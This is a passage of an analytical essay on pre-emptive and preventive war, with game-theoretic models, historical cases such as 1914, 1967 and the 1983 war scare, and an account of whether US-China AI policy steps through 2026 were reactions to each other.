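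The same model complicates the case for arms control. Adding weapons makes an attack on a peaceful neighbour less attractive, because any war will be more destructive, but it can also give each side more reason to avoid being caught by surprise. Chassang and Padro i Miquel expect extremely destructive weapons to keep the peace and moderately destructive ones to endanger it in some cases. They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker one has little to gain by launching one. The weaker group must still keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

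### How doubt about the rival's type spreads

A government may also be unsure what kind of rival it faces, whereas Schelling's householder knew the chance that the burglar was a killer. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe a model in which each side knows its own reluctance to attack but can only guess at the other's. A few possible types of rival will attack whatever happens. Fear of them drives the least reluctant of the peaceful types to strike, which raises the danger and frightens the next least reluctant into striking too.

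The threshold formula shows how far this can go. Suppose a state loses 80 if both strike and 170 if only its rival strikes. Each government knows its own *S*, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. The rival also has a 5 per cent chance of being committed to attacking. At a 5 per cent risk, only governments with an *S* below about 5 would strike. But the rival might be one of those, so the risk is really 11 per cent, and at that level some governments with a higher *S* would strike too. Repeating the calculation raises the risk to 18, 28, 47 and 98 per cent, and then to certainty. Starting with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a committed attacker leads to the same result in more steps.

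If the rival's first strike would cause a loss of 120 instead of 170, the same 5 per cent of committed attackers still frightens a few others, but each round adds less risk than the one before, and the total levels off at about 11 per cent. So a change in what leaders believe about the damage from a first strike can determine whether fear stays limited or spreads to everyone.

Baliga and Sjöström get certain war only if governments are very uncertain about their rivals and no type of government would refuse to attack even if it expected an attack. Governments that would refuse could stop the spread. Talking, which is Fearon's answer, can sometimes stop it too. In one version of the model, governments exchange non-binding messages. If committed attackers are rare enough, the governments most averse to war will risk waiting after both sides have sent a friendly message. In another version,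 a government can show that it is peaceful by not mobilising, but this risks disaster if the other side is bent on war.

The model was first used to explain arms races. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), each side chose whether to buy new weapons, and a small chance of facing a rival who would certainly buy them could make both sides buy. The same uncertainty can therefore drive a build-up over several years and then a decision to attack in a single night.

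### Pre-emption as an obstacle to a deal

Fearon had another reason for doubting that pre-emption alone causes wars. If striking first were so advantageous that some state would always do it, states with the same weapons would never have been at peace before the war, but they usually were. He thought that first-strike advantages mostly contribute to war by making other disputes harder to settle.

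Suppose two states dispute an island that is worth 1 and can be divided, and a war would cost each state 0.1. If each has an even chance of winning no matter who attacks first, war is worth 0.4 to each, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 0.55, each needs at least 0.45, and the range of acceptable divisions shrinks by half. If it raises the chance to 0.65, each needs at least 0.55, which no division can provide. Both would still prefer many divisions to a war in which they attack at the same time, but whichever division they agree to, at least one of them would do better by breaking the agreement with a surprise attack.

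A belief in offensive advantage encourages pre-emption when a state thinks it will fare much better by attacking today than by being attacked today. Not everything called an offensive advantage has this effect. Fearon pointed out that some weapons make wars more decisive, so total victory and total defeat both become more likely and stalemate less likely. Leaders who care most about survival may then become more cautious. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, dispute the usual view that states are always worse off as attack gets easier. In their model, states do best when defence has a strong advantage, but increasing offensive advantage makes them worse off only up to a point, after which they do better again.

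### Preventive attack and promises nobody can enforce

States launch preventive attacks, unlike pre-emptive ones, because they expect a shift in power. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) distinguishes races to build more of an existing weapon from races for technologies, such as advanced AI, that could suddenly make one state much stronger. A state that expects its rival to develop such a technology first may attack to prevent it.

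War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both could gain from a peace in which the rising state promises to be generous later. Fearon argues that such a deal can fail because nobody can hold the rising state to its promise. Both sides know in advance that it will want to renegotiate once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

In a simple example, two states compete for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6, and the winner would take both prizes. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 0.05. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

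- War now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state.
- Peace is worth at most 1. The rising state could hand over the whole of this year's prize, but next year a war would be worth less than nothing to the declining state, so the rising state could offer it nothing and get away with it.

The declining state attacks, even though both states would do better if they could bind themselves to an agreement. War gives the declining state 1.1 and the rising state 0.7, while an agreement on how to split the prizes could give them totals of 1.2 and 0.8. But by next year the rising state would have no reason to keep the agreement.

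If war costs 0.3 instead of 0.1, attacking is worth only 0.9, and the declining state waits even though it expects to lose next year's prize. If war costs 0.1 but the state's chance of winning stays at 0.6, it can insist on 0.5 next year. Peace can then be worth 1.5, so the state has no reason to attack. At that cost, it gains from attacking now only if its chance of winning will later fall below 0.2, so it can tolerate quite a steep decline from 0.6.

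Both governments in this example agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives, and neither has made a mistake. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, and may not even expect its rival to attack later. Better intelligence or warmer relations might therefore help little, though both can help a great deal with the burglar's problem. As a remedy, Fearon suggested that the rising state give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains.

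The result also depends on who sets the terms next year. In Fearon's model, the rising state does. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers. In the example, the declining state would then have to give its rival only 0.85, which is what the rival could get by fighting, and could keep 0.15. Peace would be worth 1.15 to the declining state, just more than the 1.1 from war, so it would wait. Powell's general rule is that war becomes unavoidable when the shift in power in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

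Powell also showed that pre-emption and prevention have the same cause. A state that decides not to strike first today gives its rival the chance to do so tomorrow, which is a shift in power. The larger the advantage of going first, the larger the shift. If it is large, the state faces the same problem as the declining state in the example, but has hours instead of years to act. Powell described a separate motive that comes from the arms race itself. A state that would have to spend heavily forever to deter its rival may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper.

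### Which beliefs about AI matter most

Leaders' beliefs about AI enter these calculations in different places, and some of them affect prevention much more than pre-emption.

| Belief about AI | Effect on pre-emption | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Change will be fast | Less time to check a warning, so more risk of a false alarm | The later chance of winning falls before the state can catch up |
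| The advantage will be large | *S* falls and *R* rises, so the threshold falls | The later chance of winning falls further |
| The advantage will last | Little effect during a crisis | More future prizes depend on acting now |
| War will be cheap | *S*, *B* and *R* all fall, and the threshold falls with *S* | Attacking now is worth more |

A declining state has a much stronger reason to attack if it expects the decline to last. In the example with two prizes, it attacks only if war costs less than 0.2, or a tenth of everything at stake. With ten yearly prizes and a permanent decline, it attacks at any cost below 5, or half of everything at stake. Even letting the declining state set the terms no longer prevents war at the original cost of 0.1, because war is now worth 5.9 to that state and peace only 1.55. This is why the belief that second place in AI would be permanent is more dangerous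 than the belief that it would be damaging. If both sides expect the lead to fade, the leader is the one with a reason to attack, because it expects to decline and can use its advantage only while it lasts.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. A state with a decisive advantage could by definition ignore any treaty it had signed, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. Delaney thinks that a country which develops superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage, and that its rivals might rationally go to war to stop it. Delaney calls such a war pre-emptive, but the motive is preventive. One reader replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 per cent, because it would be very hard to remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, and that other governments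 would probably be sceptical too.

How much that disagreement matters depends on the other beliefs. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its chance of winning will collapse to 0.05 or stay at 0.6. With two prizes and a war cost of 0.1, it should attack only if it thinks a collapse is more than 80 per cent likely. With ten prizes and the same war cost, that threshold drops to 8 per cent, low enough that even the sceptical reader's estimate might not rule out an attack. But a war cost of 0.1 is unrealistically small when ten prizes are at stake and the rival has nuclear weapons. A war cost of 4.5 raises the threshold to 44 per cent, and at 5 or more the state should never attack. A government that expects nuclear retaliation can therefore believe that AI will transform the balance of power and still have good reason to wait. The most dangerous combination is believing both that the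 rival's lead would be permanent and that a war to prevent it would stay small.

Secrecy makes all of these estimates harder to correct. Delaney expects a rival's AI to become even harder to judge from outside if developers keep their best models internal for longer. Openness would help a government whose rival is weaker than it fears, but it could do harm if the rival turned out to be further ahead than anyone had guessed.

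## Has belief in the offensive caused wars before?

People most often cite the First World War. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with Germany's backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th. Russia supported Serbia, France was Russia's ally, and Britain had looser ties to both. By 4 August Britain, France and Russia were at war with Germany.

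Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blamed much of this on a belief that had spread through Europe's armies and governments over the previous decades, that attackers have the advantage and wars are short. If he is right, a mistaken belief helped produce an arms race, then a crisis nobody could control, and then a war.

### What the generals believed

Quick-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all made defence easier. The Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown that entrenched troops could inflict heavy losses on men advancing in the open. Europe's armies planned to attack anyway. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a mathematical proof that better firearms favour the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the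 margin grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the proof leaves out the protection that trenches give defenders.

Some officers conceded that defenders would have the advantage on the battlefield but still thought only attacking could win a war. Others trusted in morale, which they thought attacking would raise.

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive*, traced the mistaken belief in the offensive to the armies themselves. An offensive strategy justifies a bigger army and leaves more of the planning to generals, and civilians were too weak to overrule them. His book *The Ideology of the Offensive* describes French officers resisting army reforms. Everyone agreed that reservists were good only for defence, so the officers insisted that France had to attack. For the same reasons they discounted Germany's reservists, an error that nearly proved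 fatal in August 1914.

General Alfred von Schlieffen's war plan for Germany shows how such a belief can create a deadline for attacking. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Russia had more men but needed longer to assemble them, so most of the German army would march through Belgium, defeat France within weeks and then turn east. To get through Belgium, it needed to capture the railway junction at Liège with its bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could prepare the city's defence. The plan therefore called for an attack as soon as mobilisation began, whereas other armies could mobilise and then wait at the frontier.

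The planners kept the Liège operation so secret that even the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it. British and Russian ministers therefore went on treating mobilisation as an expensive warning that still left time to talk.

### July 1914, hour by hour

Van Evera tested whether the war was pre-emptive by examining five moves, and asking whether each government thought it would gain by going first.

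| Move | Date | What the government feared | Done openly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian preparatory measures | 25–26 July | Austria-Hungary would crush Serbia | No |
| French preparatory measures | 25–30 July | Germany was already preparing in secret | No |
| Russian mobilisation against Austria-Hungary | 29 July | Austria-Hungary would mobilise unnoticed, as it had in 1912 | Yes |
| Russian general mobilisation | 30 July | Germany would complete its preparations in secret | No |
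| German attack on Liège | 4 August | Belgium would prepare the city's defences | No |

The leaders thought a lead of one to three days would matter a great deal. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean giving up ten to twelve miles of territory. A Russian general warned that Russia could lose the war before it had time to draw its sword.

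They were also too optimistic about secrecy. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently did not realise that general mobilisation meant putting up posters, and the German ambassador astonished the ministry by bringing one in the next morning. Van Evera found that governments usually detected signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. He estimated that mobilising first could gain a government two to four days at most. That lead would have meant little to a government that trusted its defences, but it was worth taking risks for if a government expected the war to be decided in its opening weeks.

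Some evidence points the other way. Germany openly warned Russia before mobilising, France held back its full mobilisation until Germany had sent its ultimatums, and the Prussian war minister thought Germany could safely start two or three days after Russia. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

The evidence that Germany fought a preventive war is stronger. Russia was about to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years and was building railways towards the German border. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the foreign secretary that Germany could still match its enemies but would not be able to in two or three years, and asked him to provoke a war soon. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". German leaders expected their chance of winning to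 collapse by about 1917, which put them in the position of the declining state in the commitment models. Part of the Russian build-up that frightened them was a response to the expansion of the German army after 1912.

### How much of this survives the critics?

The offensives of 1914 were less hopeless than the trench warfare of 1916 suggests. *1914 Revisited* (Sagan 1986) points out that the German army came close to taking Paris. Van Evera replies, in effect, that it got that far only because the French were also attacking, into Alsace-Lorraine, when they should have been defending their frontier. Both points can be true, because an attack is more likely to succeed against an enemy who also believes in attacking. Two armies with the same mistaken doctrine can therefore make each other's plans look sensible.

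Sagan's more important objection is that the great powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. Russia had to be able to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia. France had to threaten Germany to keep the whole German army from falling on Russia, and Germany had to threaten Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. An army that can only defend its own border can do little for a distant ally, as France's eastern European allies discovered in 1938 and 1939. Sagan accepts that defensive doctrines would probably have reduced the pressure to pre-empt in 1914, but they would have meant abandoning exposed allies. If so, a better understanding of machine guns would have changed the war plans less than Van Evera supposes. That would not make the plans any less dangerous once they existed, since waiting still put a side at a disadvantage.

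Marc Trachtenberg doubts the popular account that railway timetables dragged statesmen into war in 1914 (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017, *New Light on 1914?*). Russia's ministers chose their preparatory measures at meetings on 24 and 25 July, before Austria-Hungary had declared war. They tried to hide these measures, which suggests they knew Germany might react. In his view, leaders knowingly took large risks, partly because the danger of war gave each side its only hope of extracting concessions. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, similarly describes Bethmann Hollweg as taking a "calculated risk" by backing a local war against Serbia while accepting that it might become a continental one. Lebow (2014), in *What can International Relations Theory learn from the Origins of World War I?*, adds that leaders tended to exaggerate their constraints.

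Trachtenberg's account weakens the idea of an accidental war more than that of a pre-emptive one. He also stresses that German generals pressed for action because they were learning what Russia was doing. Moltke wrote on 28 July that the military situation was getting worse "from day to day". A government can know that its preparations may set off a rival's and still go ahead because it wants a head start.

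The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, thinks the order of the mobilisations hardly matters. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, while France and Russia mobilised because they correctly saw that war was coming. If he is right, the fear was barely reciprocal. Van Evera thinks Germany preferred a continental war to peace but narrowly preferred peace to a world war, and tried to pull back after 29 July, when it realised that Britain would fight. The evidence doesn't settle who is right.

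The most damaging criticism is that German leaders may not have believed in the offensive at all. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that they did not misjudge modern warfare, had no blueprint for a quick victory and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. Trachtenberg collects evidence consistent with this. Internal General Staff analyses had concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army. When an Austrian general asked Moltke in May 1914 what he would do if the western attack failed, Moltke shrugged, said he would do what he could, and added that Germany had no superiority over the French.

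Other evidence suggests real confidence in a quick victory. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. Germany also made few economic preparations for a long war, which would be odd if its leaders expected one. Perhaps different people believed different things, or the same people sounded more confident in company than in private.

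Lieber's argument seriously weakens the pre-emptive explanation, but it weakens the preventive one much less. Moltke could favor war without thinking an attack on France would be easy, as long as he thought Germany's chances were poor in 1914 and would be worse in 1917. Even that requires some belief in the enemy's offensive power, because a German general who trusted his own trenches and machine guns could have let Russia finish its railways.

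So the belief that most clearly influenced events in 1914 was that Russia would soon be able to overrun Germany. Van Evera goes much further, arguing that if Europeans had understood the power of the defence, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would very likely have been a minor disturbance, soon forgotten. That overstates the effect of one belief, given Sagan's point about alliances and the many German leaders who wanted a wider empire.

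### June 1967, when the belief was right

Israel did benefit from striking first in the Six-Day War. In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops against Syria. President Gamal Abdel Nasser moved his army into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel called up its reserves, which took so many people out of their jobs that the country could not stay mobilised indefinitely. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

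Egypt's aircraft stood in the open, without hardened shelters. On the morning of 5 June the Israeli air force attacked their bases, and by the end of the day it had destroyed about 300 aircraft, mostly on the ground. The Egyptian army in Sinai then had to fight without air cover, and the war was over in six days.

Both sides had reason to expect something like this. British and French aircraft had wrecked much of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1956. Egypt's commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, had prepared an attack on Israel for late May 1967. A CIA memorandum of 26 May estimated that Israel could control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first, and within two or three days if Egypt did.

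In that estimate, American intelligence expected Israel to win whoever attacked first, so a first strike would save time and lives but would probably not decide whether Israel survived. It is also unclear whether Egypt was about to attack. Menachem Begin, who had been an Israeli minister at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that an attack was coming. He said Israel had decided to attack. The war was partly pre-emptive, but Israel also wanted to reopen the straits, restore deterrence and end a mobilisation that it could not afford.

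Even when striking first offered a real advantage, both sides hesitated. Nasser called off Amer's attack after warnings from Moscow and Washington. In early June he told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within days, and chose to absorb it rather than appear to be the aggressor. Israel waited about two weeks after the straits closed, largely because President Lyndon Johnson had urged it not to act alone. In October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive air strike because she feared losing American support. These governments weighed the military gain against their patrons' disapproval. The simple threshold for striking first leaves out that disapproval unless we count it as part of *S*, the loss from starting an unnecessary war.

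### The Soviet war scare of 1981–83

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. He announced Operation RYAN (a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack"), in which Soviet spies abroad were to look for signs of preparation, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual efforts to collect blood. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, many of the officers did not believe in the threat. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

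The fear had a technical basis. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officials thought these could reach Moscow in well under a quarter of an hour, perhaps before anyone could order retaliation. The Americans said the missile did not have the range, but Soviet behaviour depended on whether Soviet leaders believed them.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

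How close this came to war is still disputed. A CIA estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and that much of the war talk was propaganda against the new missiles. But *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". It also described a KGB computer model that scored Soviet strength relative to American strength, which was set at 100. The KGB considered a score of 60 or more safe, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses records from the Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN was still at an early stage, that Soviet intelligence recognised the exercise as an exercise, and that Soviet leaders never came close to ordering an attack.

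The Soviet alerts are well established, but it is not well established that Soviet leaders believed war was days away. Even if they did, only the Soviet side was afraid, so there was no American fear to reinforce theirs. That is why Perroots's decision not to raise the American alert level mattered. Moscow would have taken a higher alert as the very sign RYAN's officers were watching for.

Soviet leaders also had better options than shooting first. They had submarines at sea, and they were developing Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders even if an attack had killed the leadership.

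### How often has it happened?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that the attacker started mainly because it expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War. China intervened as American-led forces approached its border, and its leaders feared that the Americans would come further.

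Three wars in 67 is less than 5 per cent, and if Lieber is right about 1914, the count should be two. Reiter's explanation is partly the one Nasser and Meir gave, that striking first hurts a state politically because it looks like the aggressor and can lose the support of others. He also found that fear of an imminent attack was never the only motive, since all three attackers already saw their opponents as deeply hostile and had other reasons to fight.

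Reiter's count is good evidence against treating the powder-keg picture of Europe in 1914 as a general model of how wars begin. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous a particular crisis would be if both sides believed that striking first brought an advantage. Estimating that risk requires the number of such crises, which a count of wars does not provide. If there were 300 and three ended in pre-emptive war, the risk was 1 per cent each time, but if there were only ten, it was 30 per cent.

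Governments also try to avoid such situations by building shelters for their aircraft and putting missiles in submarines, so the rarity of pre-emptive war may partly reflect successful precautions. As Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* notes, smaller first-strike advantages can also contribute to other kinds of war, as in Fearon's bargaining model, and a count of pre-emptive wars would miss these. Pre-emptive wars can also be disastrous even if they are rare, since millions of people died in one of Reiter's three cases.

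### Statistical tests

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested the broader claim that the offence-defence balance is the "master key" to war and peace. They counted wars and militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force, across the whole international system over time. They used event count models, a kind of regression for how often events occur, to test whether these counts changed with the balance. The results cast doubt on offence-defence theory, while other explanations of conflict that they tested had important explanatory power.

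This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the balance explains most wars, but it is a weaker test of whether a shared belief in attack makes a crisis more dangerous. A system-wide measure gives every pair of states the same balance, but in 1967 the balance between Israel and Egypt depended on Egypt's aircraft having no shelters. A measure based on technology would also count 1914 as a year when defence had the advantage. The outbreak of war would then be evidence against the theory, even though Van Evera's argument is that leaders believed attack had the advantage.

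Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, judged the theory much more favourably, based on case studies of Europe and the United States since 1789 and of ancient China. He thinks that the perceived balance has larger effects than the real one, and that leaders imagine an offensive advantage more often than they have one. But a theory based on beliefs is hard to refute, because it is easy to infer from an attack that the leaders believed in attacking. Establishing their beliefs from other evidence is also hard. Historians have had the German war plans, letters and diaries for decades, and they still disagree about what Moltke believed in 1914.

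## Are the United States and China reacting to each other in AI?

The evidence on the AI competition between the United States and China is mostly public plans, speeches and trade rules, along with their dates. Historians of 1914 have the letters and diaries of the people who made the decisions. The public evidence is still enough for a rough version of the test that separates reaction from internal momentum, which is to establish what a government knew about its rival when it acted and whether it would have acted anyway.

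| Date | Step | Reason given at the time | Likely without the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2014 | US Third Offset strategy | Chinese and Russian military modernisation | No |
| July 2017 | China's AI plan | Growth, security and international competition | Yes, perhaps later |
| March 2021 | Report of the US AI commission | China's AI plans and progress | No |
| Oct 2022 | US chip export controls | Chinese weapons development | No |
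| Aug 2023 | US Replicator drone programme | China's numbers of ships, missiles and people | Partly |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 model | A company's research goals | Not without American models to follow |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | A race for global dominance | Mostly |
| Dec 2025 | US approval of H200 chip sales | American jobs and revenue | It runs against the rivalry |
| Oct 2026 | China's draft AI export controls | Routine update, national security | Partly |
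| Nov 2026 | US rule on renting chips abroad | Chinese firms getting round the controls | No |

### From the Third Offset to the chip controls

In November 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for technologies to offset the growing strength of rival armed forces. The United States had offset the Soviet Union's larger forces with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Officials expected this third offset to rely heavily on AI and autonomous machines. Kot (2025) notes in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that some analysts date the AI competition from this decision. The decision was a reaction to China, but mainly to Chinese missiles that threatened American bases and aircraft carriers, and hardly at all to Chinese AI.

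Rivalry with the United States probably explains the timing and ambition of China's 2017 AI plan better than it explains the plan's existence. The State Council published the plan in July, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and described AI as "a new focus of international competition". The Obama administration had published an AI research strategy nine months earlier. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Chinese officers had also been studying the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, and the American analyst Elsa Kania concluded in 2017 that American initiatives had influenced their early thinking about AI. But the Chinese government had already issued two broad technology plans in 2015, and an AI plan would have fitted the series whatever the Americans did.

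The American reaction to the plan is easier to show. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. In its 2021 report the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended spending five times as much on military AI and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Many of the commissioners came from the technology industry, which stood to gain from the spending. Even so, Congress probably would not have created such a commission without a Chinese competitor.

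On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying that the Chinese military was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen later insisted that the controls were not meant to hold back China's economy. An industry expert quoted by Kot would have considered such rules "an act of war" five years earlier.

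Officials also had a motive that didn't depend on any particular Chinese weapon. Three weeks before the controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, rather than only a couple of generations, as before. According to Transformer, concern about AGI was part of the reason for the controls, and that concern grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Commercial interests explain little of the policy, because the controls cost American chipmakers sales in a huge market.

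China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and that summer it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington tightened the chip controls again. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed later that month to suspend both measures for a year.

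These are the clearest reactions in the sequence, and none of them involved building more AI. China retaliated where it had leverage and stepped up its efforts to make advanced chips at home. However, it had set up the main state fund for domestic chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the controls.

The Replicator programme was another American response to something other than Chinese AI. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, she promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to overcome China's advantage in "mass", meaning more ships, missiles and people. The war in Ukraine had also shown what cheap drones could do, so the Pentagon would probably have bought more of them anyway. The programme cost about $500 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. Richardson's equations treat each side's arms as a single stock, so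 they can't show that the United States was buying AI weapons in response to Chinese shipbuilding.

### DeepSeek and the turn towards commerce

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent one, o1, four months earlier. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that although OpenAI kept its methods quiet, the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. R1 was therefore a reaction to an American advance, but it came from a company that wanted to match a competitor's product, which is enough to explain it without assuming that a government was frightened.

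On the day R1 came out, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke it. But R1 can't have caused the decision, because the Republican platform had promised it six months earlier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responded to R1 by arguing for stricter export controls. He told ChinaTalk that the reaction to DeepSeek had prompted him to write an essay on them.

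The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Its measures include removing regulation, speeding up the construction of data centres, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. AI companies with close ties to the White House wanted most of these measures anyway. But the language also drew a reaction abroad. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the opening line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. A single remark is weak evidence of Beijing's thinking, but it illustrates how a slogan meant for a domestic audience can increase a rival's fears.

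The decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China is the hardest to reconcile with an arms race. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden adviser testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee on 2 December that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which earlier controls had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. David Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. His argument makes sense if winning means gaining market share, but much less sense if it means reaching AGI first.

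China published draft export controls on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 additions in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. The commerce ministry called the draft routine and said it was aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would protect tools that Beijing considers vital to competing with Washington.

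Both descriptions are partly right. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was already considering controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and chip designs, so the draft was not a hurried reply to anything that happened that autumn. Seventeen of the 40 technologies have nothing to do with AI, and China, as the world's largest maker of solar panels, has an obvious commercial reason to keep its know-how at home. But commercial motives don't easily explain the ban on exporting AI built for national defence. China had also been subject to American technology controls for four years, and was now adopting the same kind of controls itself.

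The next American step responded to Chinese firms that could not import advanced chips and were renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before selling large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also required licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and a deadline on a minerals deal was approaching (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

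Two weeks later Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) thought this would probably speed up the shift to Chinese chips. This is an ordinary action-reaction dynamic. Controls lead to evasion, evasion leads to tighter controls, and tighter controls lead to threats of retaliation and more investment in replacing American chips.

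Even here, American policy had conflicting aims. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion are in Chinese hands. Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but reinstated him 11 days later after hearing from senior US government officials. Trump said he had felt very strongly that Huang should return. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American controls as divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the rules.

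### What leaders expect AI to bring

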